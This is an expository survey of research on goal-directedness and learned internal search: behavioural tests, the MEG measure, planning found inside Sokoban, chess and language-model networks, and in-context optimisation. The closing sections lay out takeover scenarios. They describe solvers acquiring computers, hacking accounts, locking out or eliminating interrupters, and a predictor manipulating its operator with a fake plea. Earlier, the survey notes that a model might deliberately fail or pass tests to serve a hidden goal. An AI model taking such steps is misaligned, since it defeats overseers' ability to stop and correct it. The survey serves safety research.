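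They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. For example, suppose the Q-learner in the corridor has learned to go right, and somebody then reverses its motors so that the command "right" moves it left. If learning is still on, its first "right" in cell 3 takes it to cell 2, and the update rule lowers that entry from 1 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. As long as it keeps trying both commands, the two columns of its table eventually swap, and it reaches cell 4 again by commanding "left". If learning is off, it goes on commanding "right", runs into the wall at cell 1 and stays there.

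So the agent with the finished table fails the test, although by Skalse's definition it steers as long as nobody reverses its motors. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That seems right about where the steering came from. But a thermostat that fails the test still keeps the room warm, and a company deciding whether to release a finished model needs to know what the model does on its own.

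A model with fixed parameters won't necessarily fail this test. People pass partly because they change what they do when someone tells them that an action now has a different effect. A language model told the same thing may also change its next action, even though its parameters stay fixed. The test might therefore count some trained language models as agents, at least when the prompt describes the change.

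The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the variable a system is actually pursuing is left out, the method may label one of that variable's causes as the goal. If a person and a robot helper share an objective, the method treats them as one agent.

### Scoring choices against guesswork

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes or a no. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a matter of degree, and proposed a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It models the system as a noisy maximiser of some utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. It then measures how much better this model predicts the system's choices than uniform guessing does:

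MEG_U(π) = max E_π [ Σ_D ( log π_maxent(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, U is the utility function, D is a decision, Pa_D is the information available for that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is an average over what happens when the system follows π. The model, π_maxent, is as random as possible while achieving a given average utility. The maximum is over the models for every achievable average utility, so we don't have to assume that the system is good at maximising U.

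For a single decision, the model assigns each option a probability proportional to e^(βu), where u is the option's expected utility. If β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, mistakes become less likely.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or its right, and goes towards it with probability q. The best model of the mouse also goes towards the cheese with probability q, so the score in bits is

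1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| Always | 1 bit |
| 80% of the time | 1 − 0.258 − 0.464 ≈ 0.28 bits |
| 50% of the time | 0 bits |
| Never | 1 bit |

MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they give 0.69 for the mouse that always gets the cheese and 0.19 for the one that gets it 80% of the time. The mouse in the last row, which always avoids the cheese, scores the same by design as the one that always gets it, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. They mention that a minus sign could be added to distinguish the two. The unsigned version seems better for recognising steering, since a system that reliably prevents something is also steering.

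These bits measure the evidence for a goal-directed model over a random one and add up over several decisions, whereas Yudkowsky's bits measure how rare an outcome is. The corridor agent with its finished table makes three moves from cell 1. For the goal of being in cell 4 after three moves, it scores 3 bits, the maximum possible, even though it failed Kenton and colleagues' test.

An observer who doesn't know the utility function can try a whole class of them and keep the one that fits best. But if that class includes the objective "do exactly this", any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation could get the top score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore let the observer restrict the utility function to variables other than the system's own actions. They conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes wouldn't be very informative.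 It would make more sense to ask whether a utility function over customers' purchases predicts what a chatbot writes to them.

They tried the measure in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square while wind blows it towards a cliff. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to two, the score of the best policy fell from 37.8 to 21.4 on the paper's scale, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But when they used a neural network to find the best-fitting utility function, enlarging the goal lowered the score only from about 34 to 32. The agent headed for the nearest goal square, so it looked as if its goal was that square alone. The best-fitting objective may therefore differ from the one the designers gave the agent.

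They also proved that if a system affects next week's state only through tomorrow's, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state as towards next week's. An observer could therefore look for signs of steering tomorrow instead of waiting a week.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* criticises the measure for assuming a single agent. If two mice race for one piece of cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A chatbot and a customer who react to each other could pose the same problem. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. MacDermott and colleagues concede part of this when they describe a score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, so a low score may just mean that nobody measured the right variable.

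### Measurements on language models

In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a respondent applies an informal test to language models that have had only their initial training on text. If you change the prompt, such a model does something completely different, whereas the Go program AlphaGo always plays to win, so the respondent considers these models less like optimisers. But a prompt can set a goal as well as a starting point. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that if a system takes instructions, the utility function should include the instruction as a variable. A model that reliably followed its prompt would then score highly without having a constant target.

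Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to reach a goal that the prompt gives them. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would produce a 15 cm tower on average, and full use of the model's abilities would produce an 18 cm tower. If the model builds a 17 cm tower, it scores 2/3. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

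They gave each model three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, and set four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks with an unreliable ruler and stack the two tallest |
| Cognitive effort | Read the heights and say how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height |
| Plan and execute | Do the same and build the towers, although 20% of actions change at random and 20% of replies include a distracting piece of Wikipedia |
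| Combined | Measure the blocks, plan the towers and build them |

They tested each skill, such as measuring one block, separately and ran 10,000 simulations per setting to estimate how well the model would do if it used its skills fully. In March and April 2025 they ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

Most of the models fell short of full marks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their margins of error included full marks. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a worse tower than it could have. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the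 gap. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Low scores are also ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be failing to pursue the tallest tower, or successfully pursuing a quick finish. The experiment measures only effort towards the goal in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model also pursues a goal that nobody gave it.

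A more recent experiment comes closer to that question. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its moves got worse as the mazes got bigger and the walls more numerous. Reflecting or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, so the model didn't seem to depend on a particular layout.

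The researchers then added keys. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Another maze had two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the same maze had no key.

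An observer who saw only the mazes with doors couldn't tell whether the model pursued the key for its own sake or only to open the door. Its behaviour in the mazes without doors suggests a weak tendency to pursue keys for their own sake, somewhat as in Barnett's imagined maze. Some of the pickups may be accidents, though, because the model picks up a key automatically when it enters the key's square. The prompt also explains what keys are for, which could make a useless key look useful.

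### Search and untested situations

None of these measurements can show whether a system searches. MEG depends only on the policy, so a program that checked every route through the corridor would get the same 3 bits as the agent with three stored moves. A planner with a fixed model of how its motors work would fail Kenton and colleagues' test when somebody reversed the motors, even if it searched before every step. The Q-learner would pass, although it never plans a route.

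They also cannot show what a system would do in a situation that nobody has tested. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score applies only to the situations in which the observer measures it. For example, on quiet days, a delivery planner that minimises distance and one that minimises lateness might choose identical routes and get identical scores for punctuality. A test during a traffic jam would distinguish them, but they might also choose different routes in a snowstorm or in conditions the testers never thought of. For future work, MacDermott and colleagues suggest combining their score with experiments like Kenton and colleagues', because a system's true goal should still predict its behaviour after conditions change.

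Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and the experimenter is free to design those environments. They think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions. A model might fail a test because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. A model with a bad goal might also behave well, or deliberately fail, when that serves the goal. More tests of the same kind may not help with such a model, because it could behave well in those too.

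## When does training produce an internal search, and has one been found?

Tests of behaviour can't show whether a trained model searches, so researchers can either reason from the training set-up about how likely search is or look inside the network. Hubinger and colleagues had to rely mostly on reasoning in 2019, because they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. Since 2024, several teams have looked inside networks, mostly ones that play games.

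### Tuning in advance or searching on the spot

Hubinger and colleagues assume that any given level of performance requires some minimum amount of optimisation, measured in bits. The base optimiser can do this optimisation during training, by tuning the model's rules of thumb, or the model can do it while running, by searching for a good action. Tic-tac-toe needs no search because a few simple rules give perfect play. In chess, most positions are new, so rules tuned in advance have to work for all of them, while a search only has to deal with the position on the board.

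They turn this into a small model. Suppose an environment consists of N different instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. P is the number of bits of optimisation that the base optimiser can apply in total, which is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The trained model does x bits of optimisation of its own on each instance, and f(x) is the number of bits the base optimiser has to spend to find a model that can do this. It spends the remaining P − f(x) bits on tuning, spread evenly over the N instances. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the x that maximises

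(P − f(x))/N + x,

which is the total optimisation applied to each instance, provided that f(x) is no larger than P.

They don't specify f. As an example, let P be 10,000 and f(x) be x², which makes each extra bit of search harder to build than the last. The slope of the formula is then 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2.

| Instances (N) | Best x | Bits of tuning per instance | Total bits per instance | Total without search |
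|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4,999.5 | 5,000.5 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 1,000 instances, N/2 is 500, but a 500-bit search would take 250,000 bits to build, so the budget limits x to 100. The base optimiser then uses its whole budget to build the search and does no tuning, but each instance still gets ten times as much optimisation as tuning alone would provide.

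This result depends heavily on the division by N, which is right only if the rules for one instance are useless in all the others. If the 1,000 instances instead fall into ten kinds, and each kind needs only one set of rules, then N is effectively 10 and the best x is 5. The total is then 1,002.5 bits, compared with 1,000 without search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that N is vague, since an environment can be divided into instances more or less finely.

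They also assume that f doesn't depend on N, because an optimisation algorithm looks much the same whatever it is applied to. That is plausible for a family of mazes, but less so for a model that has to plan journeys, write legal letters and play chess, because it would need a different way of predicting consequences for each task.

The formula sets no limit on how much searching a model can do while it runs, although Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that there must be one. A limit weakens the result but doesn't reverse it. If the model could do only 5 bits of search, the total for 1,000 instances would be about 15 bits, which is still better than 10.

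Finally, the formula has training go straight to the best x, whereas gradient descent moves by small improvements, and a partly formed search algorithm may perform no better than no search at all. A mesa-optimiser might perform extremely well and still never appear, because every path to it passes through worse models. Hubinger and colleagues call this the question of reachability.

### A search as a short program

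Their other main argument is about compression. Base optimisers tend to favour simple models, and a search can be a short description of a complicated policy. For example, a list of every turn in one enormous maze would be long, but a program that solves any maze is fairly short. A base optimiser with a strong enough bias towards short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver, even if training used only one maze.

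By the same reasoning, a preference for fast programs should work against search, since it rewards the base optimiser for working out rules in advance. Hubinger and colleagues also expected search to be more likely in networks that carry information from one step to the next, because these have more time to finish a long computation.

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov objected that the compression argument measures simplicity by the length of a program and ignores how long the program takes to run. By that standard, one of the simplest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it repeatedly until it is in order. People like short programs because their own time usually costs more than the computer's.

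Gradient descent works under different constraints, because the designers fix the network's size and therefore how much computation it can do. Vendrov gives the example of a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Training looks for the parameters that give the best approximate answers within those limits. To be favoured by training, a search has to do better than rules of thumb that use the same amount of computation, and having a shorter description gives a network little or no advantage.

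One commenter defended another form of the compression argument, suggesting that a simple behaviour may correspond to more parameter settings than a complex one, so training that starts from random settings is more likely to reach it. Vendrov thought this needed further assumptions about how parameters relate to behaviour.

John Wentworth replied that Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow. To Wentworth, a search takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution, and it doesn't have to try options one at a time. People working on a hard problem spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies. Vendrov preferred to call that "not very search-like", since a person might evaluate a few dozen possibilities while a route-finding algorithm evaluates millions. Much of this dispute is about where to draw a line on the continuum from brute force to a lookup table. But they also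 seem to disagree about whether a general problem-solving procedure would be useful enough to a network to justify the computation it requires.

Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. He thought a network might well learn to search there, because no shortcut would take less computation. He also pointed out that human brains, the usual example of mesa-optimisers, evolved under pressure to be compact, because a much smaller genome has to specify them, whereas gradient descent sets every parameter directly.

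There is a further difficulty for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that information passes through a transformer's layers once for each prediction, which puts a hard limit on the number of sequential steps. The layers also don't share parameters, so if a search needs to evaluate positions at ten different points, training has to produce the evaluation procedure ten times.

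*Clarifying mesa-optimization* therefore predicts that researchers will find a messy collection of rules of thumb with some search-like elements. It compares such a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search through a tree of moves but relies on habits shaped by years of doing so. It also predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess won't apply one simple procedure over and over, as a human-written optimiser would. It adds that this reasoning would have to be redone for more recurrent architectures, which pass information back through the same layers.

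### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible. The standard research levels have four boxes on an 8 by 8 floor. The network, called DRC, applies the same three layers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no model of the game's rules, but it plays very well. It solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move. Because it is recurrent, it has the memory that Hubinger and colleagues thought favourable to search, and its levels are fairly similar to Vendrov's random mazes.

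In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes to look for plans inside a DRC. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while running. One probe predicted, for each square of the board, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square, if it ever would. It did far better than a similar probe given only the board. Drawn as arrows, its predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

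They could also watch the routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate as the network kept computing.

A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses what the probe detects. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for king safety in a chess network, which might instead be detecting the number of pieces left on the board. To deal with this problem, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the activations so that the probe's reading for the short route became "never" and its reading for the start of the long route became the direction of travel. When they did this in the last layer, the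 agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Random changes of similar size had the same effects in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases.

The network therefore has a plan that affects its moves, but it might not compare plans. Bush and colleagues' evidence that it evaluates plans consists mostly of examples in which a plan changes for the better.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) defined a plan as a sequence of future actions, and search as a process that generates several whole or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the best. Their probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so. But they couldn't find activations that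 represented the value of a plan, and the benefit of extra time didn't depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm would have had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, worked out much of the mechanism in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the network stores its plan in grids of numbers, with one number per square. Many of these grids correspond to a direction. A high number in a "right" grid means that a box on that square will go right. The network's parameters extend a path by a square or so at a time, starting from the boxes and the targets, and put negative numbers at walls. Negative numbers then spread back along a blocked path and erase its end, which lets another path take over.

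When a box could go two ways, the two directions suppressed each other. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared in the grids at first. Within a couple of steps, the slightly stronger one switched off the other. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This is the evidence of competing candidates that was missing in 2024.

It is less clear whether the network compares them under an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues think that the strength of a path works somewhat like an estimate of its value, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it. But the reward in training subtracted 0.1 for every step, and the strength of a path doesn't reflect its length. Short routes usually win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. So the network's preference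 for short routes comes from the timing of the process, and an inspector couldn't find it in a stored score.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. That is reasonable if we read the 2019 definition loosely, since the network extends partial plans, abandons bad ones and keeps the stronger of two competing plans. A strict reader could reply that the network doesn't explicitly represent its whole objective. Skalse's second sense is easier to apply. The agent pushes boxes onto targets from a wide range of starting positions, so it steers its environment, though that environment is only a 64-square warehouse.

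The planning procedure is also fairly general. Although the network was trained only on small boards, it solved a 40 by 40 level when the researchers multiplied its path-extending parameters by 1.4. These results show that gradient descent can reach something close to a search when the architecture lets a network repeat the same step. They don't refute *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, which made no predictions about recurrent networks.

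### Look-ahead in a chess network

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues guessed that if an ordinary network could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network, a transformer, without the tree search. The network takes a position, passes it once through 15 layers, and outputs a probability for each move. Playing this way, it has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

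They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, although the rook won't reach h4 until the third move (counting each side's moves separately).

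To measure this, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding a piece, and ran the network on the changed version. They then copied the activations for a single square from that run into a run on the original position. In layer 10, doing this to the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square averaged only 0.55, leaving out the first move's destination and the square they had changed.

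They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square through a single number, one of about 1.5 million of its kind in the network. Setting that number to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A probe predicted the destination of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

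These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, but not that it compares alternatives. Jenner and colleagues reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines of play, and say they didn't test for it. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves and processes information up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. That is closer to search, but a network could process several sequences without scoring them and choosing the best.

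A later study gives a reason to doubt that the network reliably takes this last step. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations after each layer through the network's output stage to see which move it would have chosen if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these "forgotten" puzzles.

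They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that the look-ahead was still working. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87.3% of the forgotten solutions involved a sacrifice. When they adjusted the activations so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same adjustment made it fail some puzzles it had solved before, so caution sometimes helps.

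Leela's developers train the network to match the results of a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93.1% of the search effort went to the correct move. The training criterion would therefore have favoured the solution over a safer move, but these positions most likely never came up in training. The network's preference for safe moves worked on the training distribution and carried over to positions where it did harm.

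Like AlphaZero's network, Leela's estimates the result of the game. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A simple program that compared the estimates after the two moves would usually have picked the right one. So the network contains look-ahead and something like an objective, but it doesn't consistently use the objective to choose its moves.

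Leela's network steers the chessboard towards a win, so it is an optimiser of Skalse's second kind. The evidence that it is also a narrow optimiser is only partial, and fits the mixture of search and habit that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted. The training data also came from a search, a qualification that Vendrov anticipated when he discussed AlphaZero's network. Look-ahead that a network learns by imitating a tree search is weaker evidence about tasks where there is no search to imitate.

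Sandmann and colleagues' result also matters for Hubinger's hope of inspecting a model's objective, because an inspector who found the look-ahead and assumed it determined the network's moves would be wrong in thousands of positions.

### Rhymes and written reasoning

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model concerns poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line was about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Before the model wrote the first word of that line, its activations contained patterns for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a different line that led up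 to "green".

So the model represented a word several words in advance and fitted the rest of the line to it. It also had two candidates available at once. But the experiment doesn't show that it composed a line for each and compared the results, and the final word might have been the one with the stronger pattern. Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that each explanation in this work holds only for the prompt the researchers studied. In the Sokoban network, Taufeeque's team could examine parameters that work the same way for every level.

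The rhyme is evidence of an optimiser in Skalse's second sense, one that steers its environment, only if we count the line of text as the model's environment. The model steered towards a target within that line and changed its route when the researchers changed the target. The experiment did not examine the poem's effect on a reader.

A language model can also get around the limit on sequential steps by writing. Each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so a model that reasons at length before answering can run through its layers thousands of times. Sandmann and colleagues describe such models as guiding a search over possible chains of reasoning, and note that reinforcement learning then trains the model on the chains that succeed. If a model writes out three plans, criticises them and keeps one, it has compared candidates in readable text. But the written criticisms may not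 have determined the choice, much as Leela's look-ahead doesn't always determine its move. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether current AI agents optimise a goal internally.

### Fitting a regression inside the network

Some researchers use "mesa-optimisation" for a process that involves no planning. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers* (Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, 2023) argued that transformers trained to predict sequences learn an algorithm that fits a linear regression to the earlier part of the sequence as the model runs.

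Suppose a prompt contains two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks for the partner of 3. The rule is y = wx for some unknown w. To find w by gradient descent, we can start at w = 0 and repeatedly make the replacement

w ← w + 0.1 × Σ xᵢ(yᵢ − wxᵢ),

where the sum runs over the two pairs. The estimates of w are 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and they approach 2. The predictions for the partner of 3 are 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, and they approach 6.

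A transformer's attention layers can do this. An attention layer compares the current input with earlier ones and adds up information from them, giving more weight to those that match. In a simplified, linear version, the weight of each earlier pair is the product of its x and the new x. If we multiply each weight by the pair's y, add the results and scale the total by 0.1, we get

0.1 × (1 × 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 × 4) = 3,

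which is exactly the prediction after one step of gradient descent. Further layers can carry out further steps. The network's parameters stay fixed throughout, and the fitted rule exists only in its activations.

A transformer could work this way, but that doesn't prove that one does. A commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* argued that the evidence was already good. Garg and colleagues had trained 12-layer transformers that learned small neural networks from examples in the prompt, about as accurately as 5,000 steps of gradient descent would. Akyürek and colleagues had trained a probe to recover the weights of a linear rule from a transformer's activations, and it seemed to work better in later layers, as expected if the network refined its estimate step by step. The reply was that these papers weren't conclusive and that literal gradient descent was still a hypothesis. Twelve layers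 can't perform 5,000 steps at one step per layer, so if Garg's networks do optimise, they must use a faster method.

If the hypothesis is right, these transformers are narrow optimisers, because they improve a candidate value of w under a definite objective, the squared error on the examples in the prompt. The evidence for an objective is clearer here than in Sokoban or chess, where researchers found plans but no complete score. But these transformers don't steer an environment. Taufeeque and colleagues accept the regression as mesa-optimisation but say it isn't agentic behaviour.

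In 2025 von Oswald and colleagues built this kind of optimisation into a language model called MesaNet. Some of its layers use a standard numerical method to solve a regression problem over the text so far, so training doesn't have to discover the solver. The designers built in the solver, as with the tree search in TreeQN, so it provides little evidence about how often training would produce a search unaided. Training still determines which quantities go into the regression, but the solver's objective is only to fit the text the model has already received, and it contains no term for what happens after the model produces its next word.

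## Can a pure problem-solver come to steer the world?

Making MesaNet's built-in solver faster or more accurate wouldn't obviously make it steer anything. Nick Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that more sophisticated solvers could nonetheless begin to act on the world. He makes this argument while discussing tool AI, software that does the task its user sets and has no goals of its own.

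Bostrom imagines software whose methods are good enough to manage its own search for a solution. Before it starts, it plans which areas to explore first, which methods to use, what data to gather and how to use the available computing power. It judges possible plans by an internal criterion, such as a high enough probability of finding a solution that satisfies the user in the time allowed. While looking for a plan, it "may stumble on an unorthodox idea", which is to acquire more computing power and eliminate anyone who might interrupt it.

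In *Two senses of "optimizer"*, Skalse objected that this argument begins with a powerful narrow optimiser and ends with an environment-steering system, without explaining how one becomes the other. It first establishes only that a powerful tool would be good at organising its own computation, but ends with the tool pursuing what writers on AI risk call convergent instrumental goals, things that help with almost any aim, such as having resources and staying switched on. Skalse had seen no good argument that a solver would make this change just by becoming powerful enough, and he couldn't think of one. He told a commenter that the argument was inadequate as it stood, but that he wasn't claiming it couldn't be repaired. Several people then tried to repair it, and each repair adds something to the solver.

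### Searching for a better way to search

One commenter pointed out that a powerful optimiser could also treat the choice of program as a problem, and search for the program it predicts will produce the answer soonest. But some programs affect the outside world. The commenter imagined one that makes the computer's circuits give off radio waves, contacts a nearby Wi-Fi router, hacks a bank account, and orders extra hardware for somebody to plug in. If the optimiser predicted that this program would be the fastest, it would run it. It would then be steering its surroundings to finish the calculation sooner, whatever the calculation was about.

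Suppose a computer performs a billion steps a second and an ordinary program for a task needs 10¹⁵ steps, or about twelve days. Another program takes an hour to gain control of a thousand similar computers, then divides the same work among them and finishes 17 minutes later. A search for the program that finishes earliest picks the one that takes over the other computers.

This search has two features that Skalse's linear program solver lacks. Its candidates include programs that act outside the computer, and its evaluation rewards them for what happens there. Removing either feature would stop the search from favouring a program that takes over other computers. For example, the designers could score each program with a fixed formula that counts its steps, as computer scientists do when they compare algorithms. The takeover program needs the original 10¹⁵ steps plus those for the takeover,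 so it would always score worse than a program that skips the takeover. The commenter accepted that a fixed estimate of speed would solve this particular problem. However, step counts ignore real differences between machines, so designers in a hurry might prefer to predict the actual time.

Skalse replied that the part of an AI that runs an optimisation algorithm might not be superintelligent or have access to the whole system's information about the world. The commenter thought that an inner program could build its own model of the world by using the hardware as makeshift sensors. Both agreed that the answer depends on the system's design.

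Bostrom's passage arguably includes the second feature already. The probability of finding a solution in the time allowed depends on elapsed time and on whether somebody switches the software off, so a plan that removes people can score better. If the software scored plans by how many steps an uninterrupted run would take, removing people wouldn't improve a plan's score. The passage therefore contains part of the explanation Skalse wanted, but that part concerns what the software's criterion measures, not how powerful its search is.

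Another commenter gave a counterexample to the idea that a powerful enough problem-solver will come to steer the world. An arbitrarily large computer could solve a formal problem by brute force, trying every candidate until one worked. It would be a very powerful narrow optimiser, but it would never reason about how to search. Making it larger therefore wouldn't bring it closer to steering, unless checking a candidate meant running something that steers.

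Nobody could build such a computer for hard problems. A formula with 300 true-or-false variables has 2³⁰⁰ possible assignments, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real solver for very hard problems has to search selectively, and Bostrom was discussing solvers of that kind. The counterexample shows that solving power doesn't logically imply steering, but it doesn't show what the most powerful practical solvers would be like.

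### A formula that describes the world

With Rohin Shah's SAT solver, the world enters through the problem itself, because somebody encodes its dynamics in the formula and asks for actions that accomplish a goal. A toy version needs only four statements, each of which is true or false:

- S: somebody switches the kettle on.
- D: somebody locks the kitchen door.
- U: a flatmate unplugs the kettle.
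- H: the water gets hot.

The formula is

(H ↔ (S and not U)) and (U ↔ not D) and H.

The first part means that the water gets hot exactly when the kettle is on and stays plugged in. The second means that the flatmate unplugs the kettle exactly when the door isn't locked. The last part is the goal. The only assignment that makes the whole formula true has S, D and H true and U false, so the plan is to switch the kettle on and lock the flatmate out.

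The plan removes a potential interrupter, as in Bostrom's passage, but does so because of what the formula contains. A slow SAT solver would return the same answer as a very powerful one. If we delete the second part and just state that U is false, there are two solutions, one with the door locked and one with it unlocked, and the solver could return either. A more powerful solver could handle a world with more than four facts, but somebody would still have to supply the description and the goal.

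Steven Byrnes asked Shah whether he would still group the solver with environment-steering systems if it found plans but didn't execute them. Shah answered that such a solver felt more like a narrow optimiser, while one that acted in the world felt like both kinds. Like the robot with its motors disconnected, a solver doesn't steer anything if its plan is never carried out, so this route also needs something to carry out the plan, such as a motor or a person.

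Relying on a person helps only if that person understands the plan. Anybody would notice the locked door in a plan with two actions, but might miss it in a plan with a million. One commenter argued that demand for useful answers makes this worse. If you ask for a cure for cancer, you don't want one that lowers the patient's IQ by 50 points or that nobody can afford, so you want a solver that knows a great deal about the world. Such a solver could also work out that nobody will be cured if people turn it off five minutes before it finishes. Skalse found it plausible that a system that produces such plans would be, or would behave like, one that steers its environment, and thought this was fully compatible with his point.

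A solver that can predict that a shutdown would prevent the cure still doesn't necessarily choose outputs that prevent a shutdown. The kettle formula includes the flatmate but not the solver. The solver's output would become one of the actions it chooses between only if the formula also described what people do after reading that output.

### Predictions with consequences

A predictor can end up in this position without anybody writing such a formula. Steven Byrnes's *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (2019) gives a possible example of a solver that turns into a steering system as it gets more powerful. The solver is a self-supervised learner, a system that trains by predicting hidden parts of its data, as a language model does when it predicts the next word. Byrnes had proposed earlier that month, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, that such learners could,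 under certain constraints, become safe systems that only answer questions.

He worried about what he called an interactive environment, where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states. Researchers might set one up on purpose, for instance by asking the system to complete the sentence "A promising, under-explored solar cell material is…" and then immediately training it on journal articles about whatever material it named. One could also arise by accident. The system might learn that if it "predicts" a plea from someone trapped in a computer chip who will suffer unless the next input is all zeros, an operator who sees the plea will probably send zeros, which are very easy to predict.

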